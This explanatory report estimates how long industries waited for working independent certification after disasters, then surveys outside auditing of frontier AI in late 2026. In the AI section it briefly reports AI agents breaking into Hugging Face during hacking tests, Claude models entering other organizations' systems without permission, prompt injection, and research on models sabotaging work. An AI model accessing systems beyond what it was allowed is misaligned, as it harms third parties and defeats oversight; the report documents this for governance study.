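| Length of wait | Still waiting just before | Ended | Share still waiting afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 11 | 1 | 91% |
| 7 years | 10 | 1 | 82% |
| 9 years | 9 | 3 | 55% |
| 10 years | 6 | 0 (connected devices leave) | 55% |
| 20 years | 5 | 1 | 44% |
| 25 years | 4 | 1 | 33% |
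| 37 years | 3 | 2 | 11% |
| 42 years | 1 | 0 (chemical plants leave) | 11% |

For example, one of the five remaining waits ended at 20 years, which reduced the share still waiting from 55 per cent to 44 per cent (55 × 4/5). That took the share below half, so the estimated median is 20 years.

The median is aviation's delay, since no other industry had a delay of between 10 and 25 years. Without aviation, the share of industries with a certification body would be exactly half from nine years until 25, and any median in that gap would fit the data equally well.

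The median is again 20 years across all fourteen episodes with a known or minimum working delay. American factory boilers are counted at a minimum of 53 years because nobody knows when the first one exploded. The 37 years for new medicines could also be treated as a minimum, which would not change the median.

The method assumes that an industry still without a working certification body is as likely to get one as any other industry that has waited as long. That is doubtful here, because the European Union's security rules for connected devices start to apply in December 2027, while nothing comparable is due for the American chemical scheme. If some industries never get a working body, the true median delay is higher than the estimate.

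Frontier AI is also an open case. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside assessments of AI systems still relied on public information in January 2026. Developers who gave deeper access could strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. The wait so far is just over four years, taking September 2022, when researchers documented prompt injection, as a rough starting date. Including it leaves the median at 20 years, because a wait that has lasted only four years so far gives almost no information about how many waits last 10 or 30.

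### A rough interval for the median

Eleven industries are a small sample, and a different eleven could have given a different median. Penn State's *For A Median* explains how to calculate an interval for the median from ranked values alone. Each case has an even chance of falling below the true median. With five cases, there is about a 6 per cent chance that all of them fall on the same side of it, so the range from the smallest to the largest has a 94 per cent chance of containing the true median.

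With eleven cases, the interval from the third value to the ninth misses only if two or fewer cases fall on one side:

1 − 2 × (1 + 11 + 55) ÷ 2¹¹ = 93%

The numbers in brackets are how many ways none, one or two of the eleven can fall on that side. The resulting interval is 8 months to 13 years for the founding delay, and 9 years to at least 37 years for the working delay.

Some readers will not count the nuclear utilities' institute as independent, because the utilities run it. Excluding it leaves ten industries, and the range from the second-lowest to the ninth-lowest value then has a 98 per cent chance of covering the median. The intervals become 6 months to 14 years and 7 years to at least 37 years. With or without the institute, the intervals are too wide to support a forecast, and they assume that the cases are independent, which they aren't.

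### Other reasonable dates

Many of the dates in the table involved a judgement, so the medians need recalculating with the others that had a fair claim.

| Dates used | Median founding delay | Median working delay |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest reasonable | 1 year | About 8 years |
| Main table | 21 months | 20 years |
| Latest reasonable | 30 months | 37 years |

For the shortest founding delays, the count for steamboats starts at the Henry Clay fire, 33 days before the Act of 1852, and the count for electrical equipment starts at the World's Fair of 1893. The count for garments ends when the agreement was signed, three weeks after Rana Plaza, and the count for connected devices ends at Finland's label. For the longest delays, the count for payment cards ends at the founding of the joint council in 2006, and the count for aviation ends on 31 December 1958, when the new agency opened.

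The early version of the working delay ends as soon as a body exists or has issued its first report, even if no one had to comply with it. On this measure, the delay is 13 years for electrical equipment and two for website certificates. The stricter late version moves the end point for electrical equipment to the federal workplace rules of the early 1970s, about 90 years after the mill fires, and for steamboats to the Act of 1871. It also treats American nuclear plants as an open case, now 47 years old. The Kaplan-Meier median rises to 37 years, although the true median could be as low as 20 because some cases are still open.

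Whichever dates are used, the wait for an effective check was typically several times longer than the wait for a new body or law. The median founding delay is at most two and a half years, using the latest founding dates, and the median working delay is at least eight years, using the earliest working dates. The definitions partly explain the gap, because the working delay starts no later than the founding delay and normally ends no earlier. The main finding is therefore the size of the gap, since the working delay could hardly have been the shorter of the two.

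The cases do not support a precise figure for the delay. An estimate of about 20 years relies on aviation, and an estimate of nine years leaves out the industries that still have no independent certification body.

### Asbestos and other slow cases

Technologies that caused harm for decades without getting a certification body are easy to leave off a list like this one, because there is no body to mark an anniversary or authorize a history. *Late lessons from early warnings*, first published by the European Environment Agency in 2001, helps correct for this. It covers fourteen hazards that governments and others treated as harmless until evidence of damage emerged, and gives the date of the first credible warning for each.

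Asbestos is among the slowest cases. In 1898, four years after Merrill's laboratory reported on asbestos paper as an electrical insulator, the British factory inspector Lucy Deane warned that asbestos dust was injuring workers' lungs. *Asbestos*, by Gee and Greenberg, describes what followed. A French inspector reported about 50 deaths among textile workers in 1906. By 1918 insurers in the United States and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers, a precaution that the industry's insurers later forgot. A British government study published in 1930 found the lung disease asbestosis in 66 per cent of those who had worked with asbestos for at least 20 years.

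Britain introduced rules on dust in 1931, 33 years after Deane's warning. The country now had government inspectors and a written standard, but the authorities brought only two prosecutions between 1931 and 1968. The rules also covered only parts of manufacturing and left out people who used asbestos, such as insulation workers. The inspectorate therefore failed this report's tests on consequences and coverage. New rules in 1969 still did not address users or the risk of cancer. The government banned all asbestos in 1999, 101 years after the warning.

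Part of the problem was that the harm from asbestos was hard to date. Asbestos diseases appear 10 to 40 years after exposure, so factory owners could always say that the sick had worked under older, dustier conditions. They could not make that argument about a burst boiler, which injured people immediately.

Because a ban is not certification, the Kaplan-Meier calculation treats asbestos as a 101-year wait that produced no working certification body. Adding it leaves the median at 20 years, but only just, because 49 per cent of the industries were still waiting at that point. A second case like it would raise the median to 25 years, and four would raise it to 37. With eight, more than half the industries would still be waiting at 37 years, and the median could not be estimated.

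The European Environment Agency's first volume has fourteen cases, so eight is not an absurd number. But some of the cases, such as pollution of the Great Lakes, are not products that a laboratory could approve or reject. Not every response was slow. The agency dates the first clear warning about CFCs, gases that damage the ozone layer, to 1974, and the United States banned them in aerosols in 1977.

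The agency's collection has the opposite bias from the main table. The agency chose well-known hazards after the damage was clear, and many contributors had taken part in the events they described. It also looked for false alarms, in which governments acted against something harmless, and in 2001 found none it considered suitable. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) revisited the question and examined about 80 possible false alarms. For a fair sample, researchers would have to choose technologies before anyone knew how they would turn out, for instance by taking every product named in one year's accident reports and following each for decades.

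### Hindsight, recent cases and copying

The Act of 1958 followed many midair collisions, although the Grand Canyon collision looks like the obvious trigger in hindsight. FAA (2022) counts 65 midair collisions in the United States between 1950 and 1955. A House subcommittee began hearings on federal aviation policy on 25 June 1956, five days before the Grand Canyon crash. Two more collisions, between civil and military aircraft, followed in spring 1958, according to the FAA's *Recognizing 67 Years of Advancing Aviation Safety*, and Senator Mike Monroney introduced the bill on 21 May. Another FAA history attributes the Act to the approach of jet airliners and the series of collisions. The founding delay is 26 months if measured from the Grand Canyon collision, but only a few months if measured from the last collisions before the bill.

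Choosing triggers in hindsight makes founding delays look shorter. A disaster that leads to little, such as the Helen McGregor explosion of 1830 or the Tazreen fire of 2012, is later treated as background to a better-known one that followed. Counting from the first disaster that led to a serious proposal would lengthen the delays in several rows.

Recent industries may also look faster than they are. No finished wait exceeds nine years among the five industries whose first harm came in 2000 or later, while none is shorter than 20 years among the four that began before 1910. Some of that difference may be progress, but a wait that began in 2005 cannot have lasted 37 years by 2026. The slowest technologies of this century are either open cases or missing from the list.

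Finally, later bodies copied earlier ones. The World Association of Nuclear Operators modelled its programmes on the American institute, which is one reason to exclude it from the headline count. Underwriters Laboratories or its successor appears in three of the eleven industries (electrical equipment, hoverboards and connected devices). If only electrical equipment is kept from those three, nine industries remain and the medians are still 21 months and 20 years. But the remaining bodies also borrowed methods and staff from older institutions, so the eleven industries provide less information than eleven independent cases would, and the intervals above are too narrow.

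## What shortened the delay

Two conditions stand out in the faster cases. A new body or law followed within about two years of the disaster when an organization already checked the product or someone had already drafted a scheme. Checks usually took effect within nine years when an insurer, buyer or browser maker could shut out uncertified products without a new law. Five other conditions probably helped in particular cases, but there is less evidence for them.

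### Why a disaster isn't enough

The political scientist Thomas Birkland studies "focusing events", sudden disasters that make citizens and officials pay attention to a problem and often demand a solution. His book *After Disaster* compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents to explain why only some change policy.

*Can Investigations of Disasters Go beyond Rhetoric to Yield Meaningful Lessons?*, a later article by Birkland, describes five common responses to disasters. Governments may change policy abruptly without learning anything, as Congress did with the Patriot Act after 11 September 2001. They may publish a hollow report, or make changes that have little to do with what the investigators recommended. Sometimes a careful investigation leads to no change. Others lead to a fitting change, but only occasionally, as when NASA began inspecting heat shields more closely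 after losing the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. Birkland calls the reports from the first three situations "fantasy learning documents" because their purpose is mostly rhetorical.

Several older cases fit these patterns. Congress largely ignored the Franklin Institute's careful boiler experiments for 16 years. Senator Kefauver used the thalidomide disaster to pass a rule he already wanted, and Birkland warns that influential people often use disasters this way.

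*Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) tested whether disasters were linked to reform in 85 countries. Each country had scored its own progress, from 1 to 5, on 22 activities meant to reduce disaster risk. The study compared the change in those scores between 2007–2011 and 2011–2015 with the floods, storms and other natural hazards of the earlier period. Sixty-three countries reported progress, but countries that had more frequent or more severe disasters than usual made no more progress than the others and, if anything, made slightly less.

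The scores are self-reported, and eight years is too short to capture a reform that takes 14. Unlike a technological disaster, a flood also involves no manufacturer to inspect. But the study shows how differently countries can react to similar shocks. Chile and Japan had comparable disasters relative to their own past, yet Chile's average score rose by 0.85 points while Japan's barely changed.

In a paper on climate policy, Galanis (2026) uses the term "attention–policy translation failure" for the gap between disasters' effects on public beliefs and their effects on policy. The seven conditions below may explain why that failure lasted only weeks for hoverboards but decades for steamboats.

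### Who pays, and who can refuse

Accident victims are scattered and rarely organized, but an insurer that pays for hundreds of accidents can see the pattern in its own accounts. According to a Cato Institute article, insurers can use the data behind their premiums to work out how to prevent losses, which amounts to a form of privatized safety regulation. The best example is electrical equipment, for which New York's insurers wrote wiring rules in the same year as the mill fires. Insurers could also be better equipped than governments. The historian Fressoz found that the French officials who supervised boiler standards in the nineteenth century had far fewer resources than Britain's specialized insurance companies.

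Asbestos fits this pattern worst. By 1918, American and Canadian insurers were refusing to cover asbestos workers, which protected the insurers but not the workers. An insurer can raise its price or refuse coverage instead of inspecting. *The Dark Side of Insurance* adds that insurers as a group need risk to persist, even though each one gains in the short term when its own customers become safer. How hard insurers try to reduce risk also depends on the type of customer and risk, two of the factors considered in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025).

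A gatekeeper shortens the delay by penalizing those who refuse to take part. The clearest example is the public logging of website certificates, which certificate authorities could largely ignore from 2013 until Chrome began enforcing it in 2018. The technology hardly changed in those five years, so Chrome's decision is the obvious explanation for why more certificates were logged. Electrical equipment fits this pattern less well, because fire insurers could refuse to cover a building from the start, yet a label backed by factory inspections still took 25 years to appear.

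Publicity can also put pressure on firms, though it may work mainly through gatekeepers. *Repurposing the Wheel* (Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues, 2023) reports on workshops about standards that two think tanks, the Center for a New American Security and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, ran in 2022. It gives the example of the Financial Action Task Force, which publishes lists of countries with weak controls on money laundering. Of 98 countries listed, 72 had improved their controls and come off the lists. The report calls this "naming and shaming", but the task force also asks its members to apply stricter checks, and sometimes countermeasures, to blacklisted countries. The Liberty Fashion factory lost all its buyers in much the same way after the Bangladesh Accord put it on a public list.

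### Work done before the disaster

Drafting rules, hiring inspectors and settling arguments take years, but some of that work can happen before a disaster. When Rana Plaza collapsed, the garment unions already had a 2012 agreement to revise. Having that agreement was not enough by itself, since no new companies had joined it after the Tazreen fire.

Speakers at the workshops said that a workplace safety rule from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration passes through seven stages and can take 10 to 12 years. Private standards are usually quicker to develop, and governments can adopt them later. For example, the US government now uses LEED, a private standard for environmentally friendly buildings, as a baseline for constructing and renovating its own buildings. Underwriters Laboratories (UL) similarly based its hoverboard test on existing tests for batteries and chargers.

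Early in 2023 the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a British government body, interviewed experts on certification in fields including aerospace, nuclear safety, medical devices and cybersecurity. In *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), CDEI concluded that certification is consistently among the last parts of a governance system to mature, because principles, standards and ways of testing against them have to develop first. The second part of the review adds two more requirements: a broad community of people who understand the checks, and a way to update a scheme without weakening it.

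The history of UL only partly supports that order. UL's laboratory was issuing reports years before the national wiring code or UL's first published standard, but the label with factory inspections came after both. So a body can start before its standards exist, but it may not have much effect until they do. This is consistent with CDEI's advice to begin discussing certification while standards are still developing, although CDEI's review relied on experts' opinions and did not compare how long different schemes took.

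### Tests and visible harm

A reliable test, such as UL's overcharging test for hoverboards, gives inspectors a defensible reason to reject a product. But recommending a test did not always lead to quick action. Philadelphia's panel recommended pressure tests for steamboats in 1817, and Congress did not require them until 1852.

The workshops on standards also covered medical devices, whose dangers engineers can usually trace to known features, such as an electric current above a certain strength. American regulators can therefore approve some new devices by comparing them with older ones. But each slightly changed version can pass because it resembles an earlier one, and after enough changes the product may be very different from anything anyone tested. Narayanan and colleagues call this "predicate creep". A good test can therefore help a certification body form sooner and still leave gaps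 in its later decisions.

Visible harm matters mostly because it makes it harder for a manufacturer to deny responsibility. Patients who took Elixir Sulfanilamide died within days or weeks, chemists identified the poison, and Congress passed a law eight months later. Asbestos workers fell ill long after they were exposed, which made denial much easier.

This explanation does not fit website certificates well. Hardly any of the people whose traffic DigiNotar's intruder intercepted could have noticed, yet this industry had one of the shortest working delays. Browser makers could see the problem, and that seems to have been enough. Experts could see Mirai too, but there was no gatekeeper between the camera makers and their customers.

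### Shared fate and the state

When an industry has few firms and one firm's accident can close them all, each has a reason to watch the others. The American nuclear utilities are the best example. Garment factories fit this pattern worst, because the Accord covered well over a thousand of them and they did not organize the inspections themselves.

The Accord instead had a manageable number of buyers. Five companies set the standard for payment cards, and a few browser makers decide which website certificates most people's computers accept. In these cases, the number of gatekeepers probably mattered more than the number of firms being checked.

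Firms may also accept private inspections to avoid harsher public ones, and a private inspector can report a defiant firm to the state. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) complained about the Peach Bottom nuclear plant for more than two years, but its criticism had much more effect after the government ordered the plant to shut down. The Bangladesh Accord had no such help, and a Bangladeshi court even ordered it to leave the country. Its leverage came from contracts that unions could enforce in the brands' home countries.

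### The conditions case by case

The grid lists the eleven industries from the shortest working delay to the longest, using the time elapsed so far for the two open cases. F means the condition held and probably sped up the founding, and W means it held and probably made the checks start working sooner. "Held" means the condition was present but had no clear effect, and a question mark means the case is arguable. A gatekeeper counts only if it could act without a new law. The last column does not apply where the state created the body.

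| Case | Outside payer | Gatekeeper | Prior body or draft | Reliable test | Few firms, shared fate | Visible harm | State threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoverboards | ? | W | F | F | No | F | W |
| Website certificates | No | W | Held | W | No | No | No |
| Payment cards | F | F, W | No | ? | No | ? | No |
| Garment factories | No | F, W | F | Held | No | F | No |
| US nuclear plants | W | W | Held | ? | F, W | Held | F, W |
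| Connected devices, US | No | No | No | ? | No | No | No |
| Aviation | ? | No | F | ? | ? | Held | n/a |
| Electrical equipment | F, W | W | No | Held | No | Held | No |
| Steamboats | No | No | No | Held | No | Held | n/a |
| New medicines, safety | No | No | F | Held | No | F | n/a |
| US chemical plants | No | No | No | No | No | Held | ? |

Some conditions arose only after the disaster. The nuclear utilities set up their insurer after Three Mile Island, and the certificate logs that made false certificates detectable came after DigiNotar. For aviation, the prior body is the regulator that existed before the Grand Canyon collision of 1956, and it could not have shortened the wait that ended in 1928.

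In five of the six industries with a gatekeeper, the checks were working within nine years. None of the five industries without a gatekeeper had working checks within ten years. All six industries with a prior body or draft had a founding delay of 26 months or less. Of the five without one, only payment cards had a delay that short.

### Seven explanations for eleven cases

Seven conditions that can each be present or absent give 2⁷ = 128 possible combinations. Eleven cases can cover at most 11 of them, so at least 117 have no example. Someone determined to explain every delay could easily find a combination that fits.

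Researchers who compare small numbers of cases in this way often use qualitative comparative analysis, which looks for combinations of conditions that go with an outcome. *The use of Qualitative Comparative Analysis (QCA) to address causality*, a review of the method's use in public health, gives a rule of thumb that, with up to 50 cases, results may lose credibility if there are more than six to eight conditions. The comparison here is near that limit, with seven conditions, and has only eleven cases.

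Mkrtchyan and Thiem dispute such limits in *A Phantom Menace*. They argue that researchers need not worry about the method finding patterns in random data, and that a widely used table of minimum case numbers causes errors. They may be right about the method, but the 117 combinations would still be missing.

By a rough calculation, if gatekeepers made no difference, there would be a 1.3 per cent chance that all five quick industries in the grid had one. There are 462 ways to choose five of the eleven industries, and 6 of them include only industries with a gatekeeper. By the same method, if a prior body or draft made no difference, the chance that all six industries with one would be among the seven quickest to found a body is 7 ÷ 462, or 1.5 per cent.

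These percentages overstate the strength of the evidence. Seven conditions and two kinds of delay allow 14 comparisons, and if those were independent, there would be about a 17 per cent chance of at least one result as striking as the gatekeeper pattern. The cut-offs of nine years and 26 months were also chosen after looking at the data. If a single entry in the grid changes, so that the nuclear industry does not count as having a gatekeeper, the 1.3 per cent becomes 6.7 per cent, and the chance of at least one result that striking in 14 comparisons rises to about 62 per cent.

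Other researchers point to quite different factors. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) studied nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and emphasized shared norms, physical assets that authorities can monitor, and cooperation between governments and companies. His question was how well governance works rather than how soon it starts, but physical assets do not seem to shorten the delay. Checks on website certificates, which are only files, were working within seven years, while the wait for chemical plants has passed 42 years.

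The link between gatekeepers and shorter delays is partly circular, because a body counts as working only if its refusals have consequences, and a private body needs a gatekeeper to give them consequences. Similarly, founding was quick in medicines and aviation partly because giving new powers to an existing agency counted as a founding, and that is bound to be quicker than creating an agency.

### Conditions the cases can separate

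Industries often had both a gatekeeper and a prior body, but four had only one. New medicines and aviation had a prior body but no gatekeeper. Their new laws came fairly soon after the disasters, but the public had waited at least 20 years for a working check. Payment cards and electrical equipment had a gatekeeper but no prior body. Cards were quick on both measures and electrical equipment was slow on both, so a gatekeeper alone is a less reliable advantage.

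The power to exclude seems to have shortened the delay more than paying for losses did. None of the eleven industries is a clear case of an outside payer without a gatekeeper, because insurers and card companies filled both roles, but factory boilers offer some evidence. The Hartford insurer, now called HSB, reports that its standards quickly became the specifications for designing and maintaining boilers. But it could not stop owners from running uninsured boilers, and Massachusetts did not step in until 41 years after the company was founded. Garment factories and website certificates had gatekeepers that did not pay for the victims' losses, and the delay was much shorter in both.

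The effect of the type of body is harder to separate from the effect of having a gatekeeper, a private company that could keep a dangerous product out of use. Legislatures set up the checks on steamboats, medicines and aviation, which had no such gatekeeper. Those public checks were working within two years of the founding date. The private and industry-owned bodies that have reached that stage took between a few months and 12 years.

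Most of the industries with gatekeepers are recent, which also complicates the comparison. Among the seven industries whose first harm came in 1979 or later, the five with a gatekeeper have working checks and the two without one do not yet. Among the four older industries, only electrical equipment had a gatekeeper, and it took longer than aviation to get working checks.

Hoverboard certification had a gatekeeper, an existing body, a reliable test, visible fires and a regulator threatening seizures. The case shows how quickly certification can start when nearly all the conditions are present, but not which of them were necessary. American nuclear power also combined several conditions: there were few operators, an accident at one would hurt them all, and the regulator was strong. The operators who formed the World Association of Nuclear Operators shared the risk from one another's accidents,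 but they were not few and had no strong common regulator. They took three years to found it.

### Fast laws and weak laws

A shorter delay is useful only if the resulting check is effective. Birkland (2009) describes the political pressure to "do something" after mass deaths. The United States rebuilt much of its emergency management after the attacks of 2001 but handled Hurricane Katrina badly four years later. Surminski, who studied Hurricane Sandy, found that emergency response and short-term concerns tend to take precedence when policy depends on disasters.

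The Steamboat Act of 1838 passed quickly but was weak. The Act of 1852 passed even sooner after the last disaster before it and was much stronger, because its drafters had begun work months before that disaster. The drug law of 1938 also passed quickly, and it gave officials the power to stop a sale.

A longer delay did not guarantee stronger standards. American chemical companies took about 20 years to accept outside audits, and the audits had no measurable effect, probably because the standards were vague enough to let firms choose modest goals. Narayanan and colleagues report a similar problem in banking, where regulators allowed a range of debt levels and banks typically chose the riskiest level permitted.

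The quick schemes more often limited their scope than relaxed their standards. South Carolina's boiler law passed after its supporters left out pressure vessels. The Accord covered only factories that supplied its members, and UL's new hoverboard test covered only one kind of product. A narrow scheme can expand later, but the products outside it stay unchecked until then.

A scheme set up quickly can also get worse over time. CDEI warns of a "race to the bottom" among certifiers, and Narayanan and colleagues note that firms may seek out the most lenient certifier if no accreditation body supervises the certifiers. A gatekeeper may increase this risk if it requires a certificate but accepts one from any certifier.

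### Ranking the evidence

The factors below are in order of strength of evidence, not size of effect. Shared fate may have influenced the nuclear utilities most, but it comes last because so few cases can test it. Gatekeepers come first mainly because of the certificate logs, where the same scheme existed before and after a gatekeeper began to require it.

| Rank | Condition | What it mostly sped up | Best evidence | Main doubt |
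|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gatekeeper | Working | Nearly universal certificate logging after Chrome required it | Partly built into the definition of "working" |
| 2 | Prior body or draft | Founding | All six industries with one were quick | Extending an old body is naturally faster |
| 3 | State threat | Working | The shutdown at Peach Bottom | Garment factories and websites did without it |
| 4 | Outside payer | The first rules | Wiring rules in the year of the mill fires | Hard to separate from gatekeepers |
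| 5 | Visible harm | Founding | The contrast between the elixir and asbestos | Present in most slow cases too |
| 6 | Reliable test | Founding | UL's rapid start on hoverboards | Steamboats waited 35 years for a known test |
| 7 | Few firms, shared fate | Founding | The nuclear utilities' institute | Only one clear case among the eleven |

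## Outside verification of frontier AI in December 2026

Frontier AI has outside evaluators but no working certification body. Six American companies have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, and Illinois will require yearly audits of large developers from 2028. No outside evaluator can yet keep a dangerous model off the American market. The wait for a certification body has so far lasted between five months and just over four years, depending on which event counts as the first harm.

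### Choosing the first harm

The first harm has to be of the kind that a certification body later works to prevent, and people disagree about which harms AI checks should prevent. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, weak information security and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. American lawmakers have concentrated on catastrophes. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes a draft bill from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The bill would have the government act only on an imminent risk that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage.

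| Possible first harm | Date | Wait by December 2026 | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection documented | September 2022 | About 4 years 3 months | A weakness rather than an injury |
| ChatGPT privacy breach | March 2023 | About 3 years 9 months | Minor |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | July 2026 | About 5 months | Other harms came earlier |
| Catastrophe as in Anthropic's draft | None known | Not started | Ignores every smaller harm |

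For website certificates, the count started in 2011 with DigiNotar's victims. If the count for AI must also start with real victims, the earliest date here is March 2023, although that breach was small compared with a burst boiler or a poisoned medicine. July 2026 is a better starting date for a body meant to stop AI systems from attacking other people's computers.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

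In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Duball writes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the hack "ignited the latest safety push" and that OpenAI now faces a class action over it.

Other companies have had problems like OpenAI's. Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organizations' systems without permission, and Meta has disclosed a testing incident, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

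The break-in may well have triggered the accord that six companies signed at the White House within three months. People at the time linked the two, and the accord includes a specific request that companies stop their models from hacking.

The event is a poor explanation for the laws on independent verification organizations (IVOs) because much of the drafting came before it, as with the Henry Clay fire of 1852. Ohio legislators introduced a bill in December 2025, Virginia and Connecticut passed laws in the spring of 2026, and two members of Congress published a federal draft on 4 June.

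The founding delay for frontier AI therefore has no clear value. METR, an organization in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, became an independent nonprofit in December 2023. In October 2025 it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of its models sabotaging people's work, and Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first real audits of frontier AI. So the first outside audits came before the trigger, as they had for certificate authorities.

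### The White House accord

President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign it.

The two-page accord describes four layers of checking. Each company should have controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended. An internal team should check those controls, and an independent external auditor or evaluator should assess whether they work. An independent committee of the board should oversee the results and make sure the company fixes any problems.

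The accord came without dates. Officials and the companies agreed on some at a meeting on 3 December, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

| Date | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan and timetable for technical controls |
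| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance |

All of this is voluntary. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing, and none of the December dates is for publishing their findings or correcting the problems they find. The White House describes the board meeting only as an aim, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. A company could also hire its auditor a month before it has any minimum standards to audit against.

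The White House announced no way of enforcing the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the accord a start. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

Promises can work for a time, as those of Britain's drug makers did in the 1960s, but the drug makers had agreed not to sell a drug that was refused approval. None of the accord's four layers commits an AI company to withhold a model that its auditor considers unsafe, so the accord is more like the chemical industry's Responsible Care program in its early years.

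### State laws

Kalkar and colleagues list the American laws and proposals as they stood in October 2026:

| Measure | Status | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia HB 797 | Law, April 2026 | A study of whether IVOs would be useful |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Passed, May 2026 | A voluntary pilot with up to five IVOs |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, July 2026 | Compulsory yearly audits of large frontier developers from 2028 |
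| California SB 813 | Law, September 2026 | State designation of IVOs, with no duty to use one |
| California AB 1405 | Law, September 2026 | A register of AI auditors by 2029 |
| Ohio HB 628 | Bill, December 2025 | Voluntary licences for IVOs |
| Great American AI Act | Federal discussion draft, June 2026 | Federally licensed IVOs to check frontier models |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Federal bill, July 2026 | Compulsory IVO assessments every six months |

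California's law is closer to accreditation than certification. An organization can earn the state's designation by showing its expertise, independence and methods, but no developer has to hire it. The designation could matter if an insurer or a large customer began to require it.

Connecticut gives companies a reason to volunteer by letting those that pass use the result as evidence in their defence if somebody sues. The Cyber Trust Mark for connected devices offers no such protection.

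Only Illinois has made an outside check compulsory. Its audits will cover catastrophic risks, and the auditors must be competent and financially independent of the developers. However, a law can require an audit without requiring the developer to pass it, just as the steamboat law of 1838 required a certificate but did not require it to be favourable.

### Congress and the European Union

The two federal proposals would go further than any state has. Under the Great American AI Act, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's AI testing office, would license IVOs. An IVO that found that a model broke the rules or posed an imminent threat would notify the US attorney general and the attorneys general of participating states, who could then ask a court to intervene. The draft would also override some state AI laws and protect IVOs from lawsuits, except those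 over willful misconduct.

Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* compares this draft with what the companies want. Fathom campaigns for IVOs, so it is not neutral. According to Fathom, Anthropic would let the government block a model that outside evaluators find unacceptably risky, whereas OpenAI would give the government only an advisory role and let developers choose their own auditors.

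Neither federal proposal has become law. Duball reported at the end of September that Trump still opposed federal legislation and that Congress was at an impasse. In June, Trump signed an executive order asking companies to let the government test their most powerful models up to 30 days before release, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). The order does not require a licence or approval (Built In, *Trump’s AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*).

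The EU's AI Act is binding but relies heavily on developers to assess themselves. Developers of the riskiest general-purpose models must evaluate those models, and the European Commission can also evaluate them or appoint independent experts to do so. The Act does not require every developer to obtain an outside certificate before release. A voluntary code of practice asks developers to use independent evaluators, with exceptions.

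Separate rules cover "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, and let many providers assess their own systems. The EU has postponed some of these rules until 2027 and 2028, according to the think tank CEPA. In July 2026, European standards bodies published their first standard to help companies comply. Once the Commission recognizes it, authorities will presume that a company following it meets the relevant parts of the law.

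### Who checks frontier AI now

METR has carried out trial risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. These companies also give it free access to their models.

The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI test some models before release. Brundage and colleagues found that a few of these tests went deeper than usual, for example by letting testers read a model's written reasoning. CAISI's future role is less certain, because the June order did not give it one and the Commerce Department would not answer questions about this from Axios' *AI+ Government*.

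AVERI, the institute where Brundage works, mainly proposes how others should audit. Its January 2026 paper, *Frontier AI Auditing*, has a co-author from UL Solutions, the company that grew out of Merrill's electrical laboratory.

Commercial auditors already certify AI companies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM and Amazon's cloud business hold certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for managing AI. To pass, a company must assign responsibility, assess risks, record its decisions and respond to problems. Britain's national accreditation service accredited its first certifier under its scheme in January 2026.

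CEPA researcher Anda Bologa describes the standard as AI's first global trust mark, but it covers how a company manages AI rather than how safe its models are. Responsible Care's audits had a similar focus, and they had no measurable effect. A certificate can reassure a corporate customer without showing whether a model will help someone build a weapon.

The newest arrangement puts evaluators inside the companies. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give independent evaluators "employee-like" access before models go on sale, and Anthropic has since partnered with the consulting firm Accenture to set up an evaluation business. Kalkar and colleagues worry that developers will end up deciding which questions inside evaluators ask and under what conditions. They add that qualified evaluators are scarce and often share friends, former employers and views about risk with the people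 they assess.

### What METR could publish

METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. It took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models.

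The main conclusion of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Readers can't check most of the reasoning because, according to the report, Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not already public and redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

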